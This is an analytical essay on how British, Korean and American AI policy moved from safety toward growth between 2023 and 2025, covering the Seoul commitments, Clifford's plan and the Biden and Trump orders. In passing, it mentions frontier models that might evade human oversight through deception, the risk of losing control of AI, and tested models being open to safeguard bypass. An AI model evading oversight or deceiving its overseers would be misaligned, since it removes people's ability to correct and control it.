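One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, was among the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

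Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what a framework should contain. A company would name the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and give examples. It would explain how it planned to keep its models below those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights more closely, and would monitor how close its models were to them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

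Donelan described that last promise as setting thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models", but the companies had also agreed, in the extreme case, not to build them.

The weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed them. It faces no penalty for breaking the commitments. Companies must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involved none could comply by saying so. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would do disproportionate harm, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

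Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reported critics' two main complaints. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared AI companies with drug makers, which need approval from a regulator with legal powers and have never set the terms themselves. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop said, "They're saying one thing and doing the other," pointing out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks.

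Before the Paris summit, the companies therefore still had to define their own thresholds, and the governments still had to propose shared ones. More companies had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Who asked for the wider agenda

The South Korean hosts are the best-documented source of the decision to add innovation and inclusivity to safety as summit goals. In September 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Yoon's government had published a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles, which were freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Safety and innovation were also Seoul goals, and solidarity is close to the third, inclusivity. Yoon connected the bill to the summit in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the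 AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), where he presented the bill and said he was hosting the summit "to expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity".

South Korea had taken a similar position at Bletchley. Lee said there that governments must secure the safety of AI "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology" (The Korea Times, *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*, 2023). In private meetings, his delegation told other governments that it favoured minimal regulation.

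That detail comes from *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), a report of 8 November 2023 by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. The report is also the only sign that other countries may have wanted a change. Officials wrote that many countries had asked to meet the Korean delegation and hoped it would lead on international norms "while actively exploring additional agenda items". They did not name the countries or the items, and it isn't clear whether the other countries asked for new items or the Koreans offered them. The ministry was reporting on its own success, so it had reason to overstate the demand.

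Yoon had been open about what South Korea hoped to gain, telling his cabinet in September 2023 that the countries that lead discussions on new norms go on to lead the industries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon*. His science adviser, Park Sang-wook, said on the eve of the summit that it would help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers.

There is less evidence that companies asked for the change. Some businesses, like civil society groups, had called Bletchley too narrow, but none of the published statements shows a developer asking the Seoul summit to add innovation. Companies adopted the broader language after the governments had announced it. On 22 May, 14 of them signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge on responsible development and sharing AI's benefits, as described in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*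 (2024). Eight of the 14, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, had also signed the safety commitments. Companies may have lobbied privately, which these records would not show.

As co-host, Britain had to agree to the new agenda, and it probably needed little persuading. Its own policy was officially "pro-innovation", and it said in the April announcement that innovation was "a particular focus" of its approach. Sunak and Donelan still put safety first. In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Sunak said that "to get the upside we must ensure it's safe".

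### Before the elections and DeepSeek

The shift from safety to opportunity began before new leaders took office in London and Washington, though they may have carried it much further. The summit's agenda was public in April 2024, before Sunak called the British election on the summit's second day and before Americans voted in November. Sunak, Yoon, US Vice President Kamala Harris and Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida took part in the leaders' sessions at both Bletchley and Seoul.

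DeepSeek's rise cannot explain the shift at Seoul, because it came the following winter. Geopolitical competition could still be part of the explanation, since South Korea was already competing for rank. However, its officials spoke more of gaining ground than of losing it. Yoon also called innovation a "new growth engine for the global economy", which gives some support to the view that the shift was about economic growth.

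The timing does not fit the simplest version of the developer explanation well. When governments put innovation beside safety, the leading companies were publicly promising to halt development if they could not control the risks. There are signs, though, that the discussion around them was changing. Three weeks before the summit, Reuters reported that attention had moved from existential risk to the data, chips and electricity that AI needed, and that Altman was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. But South Korea had published its principles seven months before that report.

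CSIS saw "some merit" in the criticism that extra topics had diluted what made the first summit distinctive. French officials had already told its researchers that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit.

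## Britain after the 2024 election: the growth plan and the renamed institute

Five months before Labour won the general election of July 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that Conservative ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should offer a more positive vision. The cross-party committee had heard from 41 expert witnesses for its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

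### The Lords report

The peers pointed to the bodies that ministers had closed. In July 2023 the government disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it and promoted the use of AI in business, and in September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When the taskforce on foundation models became the AI Safety Institute that November, its work on using AI in public services stayed in the science department. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

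Ministers and officials partly agreed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, denied that the government had lost interest in innovation, but accepted that the tone of its work had veered between innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work itself had stayed balanced while the public rhetoric changed. A Conservative minister was already planning a change of tone before Labour took office, which weakens the case that the election caused the shift.

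The committee also argued that Britain could not lead on safety without strong AI companies of its own. Moez Draief, the head of Mozilla.ai, told the peers that people often learn the skills most needed for AI safety by working on commercial models. The committee feared that without such companies, Britain would come to depend on a few overseas firms.

According to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, the committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" exaggerated, but its conclusions were more measured. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, and thought one unlikely within three years, though it could not rule it out. It judged it highly likely that no threat to humanity as a whole would appear within a decade. But it also wanted mandatory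 safety tests for the riskiest models, and wrote that relying on voluntary promises from a few companies "would be naïve". Over the next year ministers talked less about extinction, as the committee wanted, but did not adopt the stricter law it had also asked for.

On 16 May, six days before Sunak called the election, Donelan (2024) assured the committee's Conservative chair, Baroness Stowell, that the government's approach was balanced and "pro-innovation".

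### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour had promised in its manifesto to go further than Sunak, with binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July mentioned such legislation, but ministers did not list an AI bill for the session. That month Kyle, now technology secretary, commissioned a plan for growth through AI from Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit.

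Britain's new government had promised to regulate AI and faced a slow economy. Within days of taking office, it commissioned a growth plan. This fits well with the explanation that governments shifted towards AI opportunity because they wanted economic growth. Trump's election victory and DeepSeek's rise cannot explain the decision, because both came later.

The Lords debated their committee's report on 21 November 2024. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell told the new government that the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities. She said that France had spent 60% more on AI than Britain since 2018, and complained that Labour had cancelled a supercomputer planned for Edinburgh. She still wanted safety tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, agreed that the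 country needed a more positive vision, but also said that AI could pose a risk of extinction and that the government should regulate in response.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered for the government. He spoke first about growth, investment and better public services, then turned to legislation. According to Hansard, he confirmed that ministers would put "binding requirements" on "the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models" and give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Like Donelan in 2023, he argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. The law would apply only to future systems and would follow a long consultation.

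It is hard to tell what the binding requirements would have contained. When peers asked about mandatory safety testing, Vallance said the voluntary arrangement, in which companies choose to bring their models to the institute, was "the correct one". He also said the bill would build on the companies' commitments at Bletchley and Seoul, so he may have wanted to give their safety frameworks legal force while leaving testing voluntary.

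Vallance took no side on whether AI could cause human extinction. He quoted Yann LeCun of Meta, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and then Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it was time to confront them. Sunak had used the extinction warning a year earlier as a reason to act, but Vallance treated it as a dispute among experts. He added that officials would keep watching for "autonomous harm".

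### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The government published Clifford's plan on 13 January 2025. Whittaker, in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*, described Clifford as co-founder and chair of Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research.

Clifford made 50 recommendations in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), beginning with computing power. He wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, the computers it provides for researchers and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumed that by then each pound spent on chips would buy eight times as much computation, so at 2030 prices the expansion would cost about two and a half times as much as the existing machines had cost. But he also assumed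 that the computing power AI requires would keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. The plan was modest by that measure, and Clifford wrote that Britain needed to "run to stand still".

He also proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning approval and access to electricity faster. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) named Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. Ministers wanted a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500.

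For public services, Clifford recommended that officials look for promising uses of AI, try them out quickly and cheaply, and then spread the ones that worked. He wrote that wider adoption of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* cites a report by the consultancy Public First, "Google's Impact in the UK 2023", for that figure. At least one number in the government's case for growth therefore came from research about a developer's contribution to the economy, which is a small but concrete sign of company influence.

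Safety takes up much less of the plan. Clifford recommended that the government keep expanding the AI Safety Institute's research and quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models. He thought any regulation should preserve the trust the institute had built with companies. He also said that regulators should report every year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation. If they did too little, he said, ministers should consider a central body that could license trial products and override the rules of particular sectors.

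Clifford's last recommendation was for a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in and support companies at the frontier so that Britain became "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Part of his argument was that the countries that decide how advanced systems work would have great influence over everyone else, including through their approach to safety. The Lords committee had made a similar case for commercial strength.

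Clifford called investment in AI an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from better infrastructure and existing tools. If it continued, a country that had not invested might have others making the important decisions about its economy. Sunak had reasoned similarly in 2023, when he argued that an AI catastrophe was unlikely but too serious to ignore. Clifford had worked on both policies, and both make more sense if AI is about to become much more powerful. Someone who expects that can want governments both to test AI and to invest in it, so Clifford's move from a safety summit to a growth plan, which followed a new assignment from ministers, doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

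### Starmer's launch speech

Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, began with Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors used AI to find a blood clot after she had a stroke. Sunak had also given a medical example in his Royal Society speech before he turned to the public's fears, but most of Starmer's speech was about the benefits. He talked about missed hospital appointments, potholes, planning applications and £14 billion of new investment in data centres, and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation".

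He spent only a few sentences on safety. He acknowledged that experts had warned of risks, praised the Conservatives for founding the AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would lead an international safety test later that month. He did not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The speech uses opportunity framing, both in the order of its themes and in the time it gives to each.

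Starmer then disagreed with the last government, arguing that the state "shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". The change of party probably did matter here. Labour was more comfortable than the Conservatives with industrial policy, in which the state backs particular companies and technologies, and AI was an obvious candidate. This gave Labour a reason to add a growth programme to the safety work, but it doesn't explain why the prime minister said so much less about danger.

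Starmer also used the word "risk" differently from Sunak. In public services, he said, people often let "fears of a small risk" stop them from taking a "massive opportunity", and the "far bigger risk" was that other countries would leave Britain behind. He called the competition "the global race of our lives". This gives some support to the geopolitical explanation, as does Kyle's statement in his foreword to the plan that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China.

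Starmer said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it." Sunak had taken almost the same position at the Royal Society. Starmer did not mention the bill that Vallance had promised eight weeks earlier. He told frontier developers that Britain wanted to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world", a phrase close to one in Clifford's plan.

### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the institute a month later, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement. Early in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and that AI could end a decade of slow growth. Later in the speech, he said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The Bletchley Declaration contained no warning that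 strong, and Starmer had said nothing like it in January.

Kyle supported the warning with findings from the institute. In 2024, AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and every model the institute tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards. He also expected new dangers from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human instruction.

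Starmer was speaking to entrepreneurs and investors, and Kyle to a security conference in Munich, which may explain some of the difference. But Kyle also put a milder version of the warning about control in his statement to Parliament and in a letter of 24 February (Kyle, 2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. The UK government's press release left the warning out, so someone who read only the release would not have learned that ministers still worried about losing control of AI.

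Kyle ruled out the topics of bias, discrimination and freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities on which the team had "always focussed". Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had focused on security from the start.

The record only partly supports them. Bias was on Sunak's original list of things for the institute to test. Sam Cannicott, an official in the science department, had told the Lords committee that the institute would examine "societal harms" and work with professional ethicists. Bias was probably never central to its work, but Kyle was now excluding it altogether.

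Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce it. The Lords committee had put that scheme at £400,000, compared with £100 million for the institute. The comparison is incomplete because Kyle also pointed to the department's work on checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly, but bias had clearly become less prominent.

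Kyle may have mentioned freedom of speech because the new American administration cared a good deal about it. His stated reason for the change was that it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

### Staff, money and testing

Kyle announced no change to the institute's overall budget or staff numbers in his speech, statement or letter. He did add a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Under the Conservatives, the institute's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which about 87% was for capital spending, a category that normally excludes salaries. In its January 2025 reply to Clifford, the Labour government agreed to keep supporting and expanding the institute but left the amounts to later spending reviews.

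Kyle broadened the institute's testing remit, instructing it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let others download them. He had already mentioned DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly the technology could advance, so he presumably meant Chinese models among others. He said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. This was a change of emphasis from November, when Vallance praised the institute for publishing a detailed report on its tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and called the report a step towards making such work public.

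*Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Clifford's plan as moving the guiding principle of AI policy "away from AI security towards economic growth". That fairly describes what the prime minister chose to talk about, but it fits the institute's work less well. A month after the plan appeared, the institute's staff were still studying weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and ministers had given them more to test. For the institute, the renaming looks mostly like new language for a continuing programme, although the change on bias was real.

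Public money for AI growth was not new either. The Conservatives had announced £900 million for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource in March 2023 and another £500 million that November, during Sunak's turn to safety. Labour then cancelled part of that programme, the Edinburgh supercomputer, before promising a twentyfold expansion of its own. The amounts are therefore poor evidence of a shift towards either safety or growth.

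### The delayed bill

Labour's priorities changed most clearly on legislation. On the day of Starmer's launch speech, ministers still promised, in their reply to Clifford, to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and to make the institute a statutory body. They gave spring 2025 as the date. The law would protect citizens from "critical risks", but its first stated purpose was to provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". In the main text of the same document, ministers wrote only that the government would "set out its approach on AI regulation".

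A month later, Kyle did not mention the bill or the institute's promised legal status in his Munich speech, his statement to Parliament or his letter to Onwurah. He assured his Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The consultation had not begun by the end of spring. The AI Security Institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, which suggests that it has moved closer to the prime minister without becoming the separate statutory body ministers had promised.

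In opposition, Kyle had mocked Sunak for warning of terrible dangers and then passing no law, but once in office he warned about loss of control and had no law to offer either. Party does not easily explain his change of position, because Labour had won the election on a promise to regulate. Either something changed after Labour took office, or ministers discovered that the promise conflicted with another one. A government that wants to be the best partner in the world for frontier developers has an obvious reason to hesitate before imposing obligations on them.

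The developers did not necessarily ask for the delay. Vallance told the Lords in November that leaders in the field wanted some guidelines, because companies lacked enough certainty to make progress. If he reported them correctly, companies were publicly asking for clear rules a few months before ministers stopped talking about the bill. They may have asked for something different in private, but on this evidence the government's wish to attract investment explains the delay better than open lobbying does.

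By the plan's first anniversary, Starmer was again mentioning safety alongside growth. In his foreword to the government's progress report, he wrote of "supporting growth while upholding the highest standards of safety". In the next foreword, the technology secretary called AI "a key driver of economic strength and hard power".

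## The United States from Biden to Trump

Britain's Labour government talked less about danger than the Conservatives had, but it kept their testing institute. Policy changed more sharply in the United States, where Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office. But by mid-2024 some people, including senior Democrats, were already using some of the language now associated with Trump.

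### The companies' promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces eight commitments. Seven are about risk, and the eighth is to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

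In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) mentioned the risks to society, the economy and national security before the "incredible opportunities". He said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He also slightly overstated the companies' commitments, saying they had to publish the results of their risk assessments. In the written commitments, they agreed only to report on their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, including the risks.

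American officials and executives had been talking since the spring, as officials and executives had in London. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House then held a second meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Eight more companies made the voluntary commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

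### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. He began by writing that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the second is innovation and competition. The other six cover workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

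The strictest rules applied to what Biden called "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. In his three examples, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, might automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or might evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Sunak had warned of a similar loss of control four days earlier.

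Developers of these models had to tell the government what they were training, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Until the Commerce Department wrote more precise rules, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report it too. Running at full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold for models in about twelve days.

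These rules were compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Sunak's government, which talked more about extinction, required nothing of developers. But Biden did not make companies pass a test before releasing a model, and Fortune (2024) reported that most of the order dealt with the government's own use of AI and with standards that could encourage businesses to adopt it. Judged by what came first and what was binding on developers, the order uses safety framing, though it also says a good deal about opportunity.

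### Harris widens the meaning of "existential"

Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She did not mention AI escaping human control. She then turned to harms that were already happening, and asked whether it was "not existential" for an elderly patient to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

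Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", which answered critics who thought the Bletchley agenda was too narrow. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, told Fortune that Harris had "opened the aperture of the conversation". Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. She said she and Biden rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, and asked Congress for legislation.

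The wider definition may have made AI safety harder to support politically. Few American politicians of either party would defend helping terrorists make a pathogen, but the parties disagreed sharply about how government should handle discrimination and false information online. Once "AI safety" included those subjects, a Republican could oppose it without addressing weapons. Trump's stated objections to Biden's policy were largely about speech, ideology and regulation.

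### Republican support for regulation

In 2023, however, many Republicans in office wanted the government to regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships, one in spring 2022 and the other in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. CivicPulse, a non-profit polling organisation, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents and got 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

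| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. A change in the mix of parties can't explain the overall rise, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first. The rise also remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and the type of place each official represented. Their test did not confirm that Republicans had moved more than Democrats, so the narrowing is less certain than the rise.

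The two surveys had different respondents, so they do not show how many individuals changed their minds. Officials who answer surveys about AI may also not be typical, and the results do not show what members of Congress or the White House think. Most respondents did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt they did not know enough to make them. Agreeing that the government should regulate AI is also easier than agreeing on how, and support for specific policies did not change significantly between the two years. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of most of these policies.

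The officials in the second survey answered before Biden announced the voluntary commitments and months before he signed his executive order, so the Republicans among them were not yet reacting to either of these Biden policies. Hatz and colleagues warned that AI might become more partisan later, and at the national level it soon did.

### The Senate's call for $32 billion a year

On 15 May 2024, while Democrats still controlled the Senate and the White House, four senators published a plan for AI legislation called *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They were Democrats Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They had held nine private forums with more than 150 experts. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the first, as did union and civil rights leaders.

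The senators, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, put spending first. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and innovation, a figure that a national security commission had proposed earlier. They devoted more than four pages to supporting innovation and less than two, near the end, to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". In that section, they asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require developers to test a model before release, but they did not propose such a law.

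They also mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction and later asked committees to study how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. They recommended funding the US AI Safety Institute, but listed it among the investments in innovation.

Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, told the Senate that "innovation must be our north star" and that the money would "secure America's dominance in AI". Trump used the word "dominance" for the same goal eight months later. Schumer also called guardrails against job losses and bias "sustainable innovation", presenting even the protective part of his programme as innovation. He said he had always put innovation first, and his 2023 proposal was called the SAFE Innovation Framework. His speech is therefore better evidence that a leading Democrat already framed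 AI as an opportunity than that he had recently begun to do so.

Many people who had hoped for rules were unhappy with the plan. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI Working Group Releases Roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in it. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) described mostly negative reactions, but noted praise from some in industry, including the head of IBM.

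### The promise to repeal

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, within about two months of the signing of Biden's order, Trump promised to cancel it. According to The Washington Times (2024), he also promised to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. The party called the order "dangerous", accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and offered instead "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

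Defense One (2024) reported that the order had by then led to guidance on how federal agencies should use AI in high-risk areas such as government benefits, and to a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. Both addressed the kinds of everyday harm that Harris had described in London. According to the Washington Examiner, other critics thought the order was too strict and feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China.

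Some of the pressure on Republicans came from technology investors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, attacked the part of the order that singled out models by how much computation they used. He feared the country would "deliberately hamstring" itself while China went ahead. His business partner, Ben Horowitz, said the two had discussed the platform's proposals with Trump over dinner. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and Musk, who owned xAI, had also endorsed Trump.

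This gives some support to the developer explanation, but the order of events weakens it. Trump made his promise in December 2023, seven months before Fortune described the investors' endorsements as new. The investors also had different interests from the largest developers. In July 2024, Senator JD Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his running mate that month, told a hearing that too much regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

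### Biden and Harris before the election

Biden's White House hardly changed its tone on AI between 2023 and 2024. In its July 2023 fact sheet on the voluntary commitments, it wrote of acting "to seize the tremendous promise and manage the risks". A year later, when Apple joined the commitments, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) used nearly the same wording: "seizing the promise and managing the risks of artificial intelligence".

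Harris put more emphasis on competition with China in 2024 than she had in 2023. She did not mention China in her 2023 speech in London. Accepting the Democratic nomination in August 2024, she promised to lead the world on AI and in space and to ensure "that America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century", as quoted by GZERO Media. She may not have changed her views, since a convention speech to American voters calls for more national pride than a speech to foreign allies. The Democratic platform still called for rules to catch up with the technology.

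In his last week as president, Biden signed an order to speed up construction of AI data centres on federal land. By then both parties wanted to build more computing power and stay ahead of China, and they mainly disagreed about whether the government should also supervise AI companies.

### Trump's first week

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's actions. The AI order is item (ggg) on that list, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. Trump did not describe AI's risks there or keep any of the AI order's safety provisions in force. The repeal removed the basis for requiring developers to report their largest models, but it did not close the AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Commerce Department, or end the companies' voluntary commitments.

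Three days later Trump signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order, just over a page long in the Federal Register (2025), made it national policy to maintain and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of "human flourishing", a competitive economy and national security. The phrase "human flourishing" also appears in the Republican platform, which is good evidence that the order's language came from the campaign.

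The two dangers Trump wrote about were that government policy would slow American companies and that AI systems would contain "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and he used the word "safe" only in citing the title of the order he had repealed. Biden had also worried about bias, but he meant systems that discriminate against people in hiring, housing or health care, while Trump meant systems with a political slant.

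In the order, Trump told officials to review each action taken under Biden and to suspend, revise or rescind only those that stood in the way of AI dominance. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not name the policies he had in mind. He also ordered changes to two of Biden's memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The White House replaced them in April but kept some of their rules in a new form. Agencies still had to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's rights or safety.

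### The renamed institute

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer hold back innovators. Britain had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February, replacing it with "security".

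The renamed centre kept much of the institute's assigned work. Its staff would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted them to examine foreign models for hidden back doors and to oppose what he saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Harris had launched the institute in a speech about harms ranging from biological weapons to wrongful imprisonment. Under Lutnick, it continued to cover the most severe of these threats but dropped most of the others, as the British institute had done when Kyle excluded bias from its work.

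The body may have survived partly because two Republican senators had recommended funding it in the Senate plan of 2024. Officials who cared about competition with China also had reasons to want government testers, and developers benefited from a single office that dealt with them voluntarily. An administration could keep the body for these reasons without believing in the wider safety agenda.

### The AI Action Plan

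Trump had given his advisers 180 days to write a plan for AI dominance. They published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, after inviting comments from companies and the public. The plan describes AI as a race that the United States has to win. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The innovation part calls for fewer regulations and suggests that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI funding.

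The AI Action Plan described risk in much more detail than Trump had in January. It said the most powerful models might create new dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It called for the renamed centre to test American models for these dangers together with their developers, and to test Chinese models as well. It also called for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, to prevent anyone from designing a pathogen with AI and then buying the DNA to make it.

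The plan's proposal for research on interpretability, control and robustness is its closest equivalent to the Bletchley warning about control. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular answer. The advisers acknowledged that developers often cannot explain their models' outputs. Their main concern was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, but someone worried about losing control of AI would fund much of the same research.

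Two of the three threats in Biden's definition of a dual-use model, weapons and cyberattacks, reappear in Trump's plan, and the third is at least a subject for research. The legal duty to report did not return. The advisers also told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk, and wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of ideological bias. Trump's administration kept a narrow version of AI safety, focused on national security, and presented it as part of winning the AI race.

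### What the change of president explains

The election explains the repeal well. Trump announced it more than a year in advance, in response to his opponent's policy, and carried it out on his first day in office. DeepSeek cannot have caused it, because the company's new model did not alarm American markets until a week later. Harris would presumably have kept the reporting duty and the work on discrimination, since she had helped launch both.

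The change of president explains the talk of dominance and competition less well. Schumer had spoken of dominance, Harris of beating China, and Biden had ordered faster construction of data centres. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) dates the argument that countries must give up regulation to win the AI race to 2022. That seems too early as a description of American policy, because Biden imposed new duties on developers at the end of 2023. But Abiri is right that the argument was available before Trump adopted it. Democrats had used the rivalry with China to justify spending, and Trump and his allies used it to justify removing rules as well.

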